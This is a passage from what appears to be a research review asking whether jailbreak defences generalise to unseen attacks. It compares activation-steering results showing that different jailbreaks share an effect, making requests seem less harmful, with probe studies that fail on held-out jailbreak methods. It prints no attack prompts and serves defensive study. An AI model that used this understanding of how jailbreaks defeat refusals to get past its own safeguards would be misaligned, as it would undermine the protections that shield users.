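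These high scores are compatible with Fomin's lower ones because the experiments held out different things. Obidov and colleagues held out attack techniques but took their harmful prompts from the same four benchmarks throughout, and Nayan and colleagues held out attacks but not sources of benign text. Obidov and colleagues also started from models that already refuse most harmful requests, while Fomin's probe had to learn what counts as malicious from its training datasets.

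The *AttentionSwitch* result supports the idea that seen examples can represent unseen attacks. But it gives little support to comparing attacks with one another, since one family worked as well as three. It fits the stable-features view better, because if a model can reliably recognise a harmful request, the attacker's disguise may not matter much.

### Do different jailbreaks work alike inside the model?

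If different jailbreaks had the same effect inside a model, training on one kind could protect against others. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, found signs of such a shared effect. For each type of jailbreak, they recorded a model's activations for many harmful requests with and without the jailbreak, then averaged the differences to get a vector for the typical change that type causes. They then subtracted one type's vector from the model's activations while it processed previously successful jailbreaks of other types.

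In the four models that were easiest to jailbreak, only 0.1% to 4.5% of these jailbreaks still succeeded on average. Subtracting a random vector of the same length left 57% to 71% of them successful, so the effect did not come just from disturbing the model. The vectors for different jailbreak types pointed in broadly similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.49 to 0.66 depending on the model, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

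Much of the transfer seems to occur because successful jailbreaks make the model represent a request as less harmful. When Ball and colleagues removed the component for this effect from the vectors, 30% to 48% of jailbreaks succeeded in three of the four models. Subtracting the vectors could also damage a model's general abilities. Qwen1.5 14B had the lowest jailbreak success after subtraction, but its accuracy on a standard knowledge test fell by 16 points. Ball and colleagues note that other types of jailbreak may work differently.

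In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 methods and trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether an attempt would succeed. When tested only on methods seen in training, the best probes were more than 80% accurate for three models and at least 70% accurate for two others.

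They then left out each of the ten most successful methods in turn. For four of the five models, average accuracy on the method left out ranged from 41% to 64% across models and probe types, and was often worse than guessing. The exception was Ministral 8B, which has no explicit safety training and where accuracy was 74% to 79%. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different methods exploit distinct features of a prompt, but acknowledge that there may be shared features their probes couldn't find.

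Their test is demanding because success rates vary widely between methods, from a few per cent of requests to more than 90%, depending on the model. A probe could rank a new method's attempts correctly and still have low accuracy because its cut-off suits methods with a different success rate. AUC would have distinguished a badly placed cut-off from poor ranking.

Both findings can be true because the two studies asked different questions. Ball and colleagues asked whether successful jailbreaks have a common effect that a defender can reverse, while Kirch and colleagues asked what distinguishes successful attempts from failed ones. Many methods could ultimately make a request seem harmless to the model, even if the features that determine whether an attempt achieves this differ from method to method.

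Ball and colleagues' result is encouraging for the assumption that seen attacks represent unseen ones, if the defence acts on the shared effect. Kirch and colleagues' result suggests that a detector trained on the features of known methods may miss new ones. Neither result gives a clear reason to use REx. If all jailbreaks share one effect, examples of a single type may be enough, without comparing types. If each method uses its own features, comparing known methods won't reveal which features the next one will use. REx would help most in an intermediate case, where attacks share an unstable feature but rely on it to different degrees.
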